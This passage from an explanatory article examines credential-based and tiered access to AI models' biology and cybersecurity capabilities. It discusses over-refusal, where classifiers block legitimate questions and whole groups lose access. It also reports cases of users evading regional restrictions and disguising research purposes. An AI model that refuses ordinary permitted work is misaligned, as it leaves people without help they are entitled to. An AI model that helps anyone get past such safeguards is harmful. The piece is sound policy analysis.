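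Wybitul argues that requiring credentials can reduce over-refusal and cannot increase it, because a provider could require them only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Other users would notice no change, and a legitimate user who would have been refused could choose to go through the check instead. Safety need not suffer as long as the checks deter nearly all attackers.

This holds if the provider leaves the boundary where it was, but a verification scheme makes moving it easier to justify. Once virologists can get access through verification, blocking virology for everyone else seems less harmful, and students or curious members of the public could lose answers they used to get. Wybitul himself recommends something close to this for pathogens, because he also wants to stop people from splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. That would mean putting some freely available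 answers behind a check. He estimates that even a crude rule would affect only 0.85% of queries, but it would affect the same people every day.

No one has tested the proposed system, and a classifier would still have to identify the category. Verification reduces the harm from a false alarm, since a researcher can prove who they are once and continue. It doesn't help an unverified user whose question about cleaning a kitchen worktop the classifier mistakes for research virology, unless that user is willing to show identification too.

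### Giving defenders a head start

Some cybersecurity researchers want companies to do more than lift blocks for approved users. Under their proposal, called differential access, a developer distributes powerful tools so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They worry that defenders may lack a capability that attackers get anyway, by stealing a model, building their own or using a freely available one slightly less capable than the best.

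The proposal has three levels of access, with tighter restrictions for more dangerous model abilities. For low-risk abilities, the developer promotes access and may pay for or encourage adoption. For medium-risk abilities, the developer manages access by checking customers and controlling which functions they can use. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer denies access by default and admits only a few defenders under close supervision.

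A developer choosing which defenders to admit has to consider how securely each organisation can handle the tool and how much other people depend on that organisation. A large software supplier may meet both criteria. A hospital or a local water company may be just as important but have hardly any security staff. A developer that admits only organisations with mature security therefore leaves out some of those that most need protection.

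One answer is to give the tool to companies that protect many others. A security firm that finds a vulnerability in widely used software can help thousands of hospitals without any of them using the model. Another answer is for the developer or a government to use the model to run simulated attacks on an organisation's systems and share the results, so the organisation benefits from the dangerous knowledge without gaining access to it. This works for tasks someone else can do for the organisation, such as testing a network, but less well for the quick questions that Scale's students asked in the middle of an attack.

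### Who gets access in practice

Anthropic's arrangements for cybersecurity resemble the strictest level. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme in collaboration with the US government. These organisations used the same model as the public but without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic planned to admit more organisations gradually through a more systematic application process.

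Anthropic first announced a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions for a small number of researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. One advantage of restricting by subject is that a vaccine laboratory can get more help with biology without also getting help with breaking into computers. By August Anthropic had a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that the program is open by invitation only. Anthropic has since mentioned a biology access programme developed with the US government for its newer models.

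OpenAI has a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers each institution's governance and its biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create high friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

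These programmes suit large, established organisations. An independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them, and a small laboratory may have no agreement with OpenAI. Students like those in Scale's study, who are learning to defend networks, would struggle to qualify as critical defenders. Wybitul warns that requiring certificates that are unavailable in some countries could exclude legitimate scientists there, and suggests that providers work with regional authorities and review such cases by hand.

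Even Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists restricts registration to principal investigators (the senior researchers who lead projects) or their equivalents at academic and nonprofit institutions. They can then add members of their laboratories. The plan doesn't itself unlock restricted biology, but it shows how a check on one senior person, usually a principal investigator, can extend to a whole group.

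The suspension in June was an extreme case of restricting people instead of subjects. The government's order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so American users lost access too. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* pointed out that security companies employ people from around the world. A blunt restriction could split their teams, slow repairs to vulnerable software and push staff towards less transparent workarounds.

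### What a credential can't show

Verification establishes who someone is, where they work or what training they have, but not what they intend to do with an answer. Anthropic's reports from September 2026 include cases where that distinction mattered.

In May 2026, Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request for help writing a grant proposal. The project would alter traits of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, related to its transmission and its ability to escape the immune system. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και βιολογικά όπλα* reports that the work was to take place at a military research institute. Such research can support vaccines or treatments, and Anthropic said it could not determine the project's final purpose.

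A stricter identity check wouldn't have resolved the question, because the person asking might have been a qualified scientist with a real post and laboratory. Another proposal in the same report, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, described access to a high-containment facility. Wybitul's system would treat such a facility as evidence that a user can handle dangerous material responsibly, but a state weapons programme would have one too. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and their scientists could easily produce credentials.

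Users' behaviour can provide evidence that is missing from a certificate. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the report presents five cases in which users evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Identity checks could make that kind of evasion harder. But Anthropic doesn't know whether these researchers were trying to develop a deadly pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. People may also hide their location to use a product that is unavailable in their country.

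Anthropic, quoted in Common Dreams, says that sophisticated users exploit the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". Each exchange looks beneficial, and the warning signs appear only when someone examines the exchanges together. Verifying users' identities makes that easier by linking exchanges to one accountable person. It also gives investigators a record and may deter people who would act only anonymously. Wybitul claims these last two benefits for even the simplest identity check.

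Such monitoring requires the provider to keep data about what scientists are working on. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A drug company may be reluctant to leave records of an unpublished compound with a supplier, and Wybitul warns that tying real names to sensitive questions creates risks of surveillance and leaks. In September, Anthropic announced a system that would store the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is available, the company lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. This protects their research but presumably leaves less data for spotting patterns across conversations.
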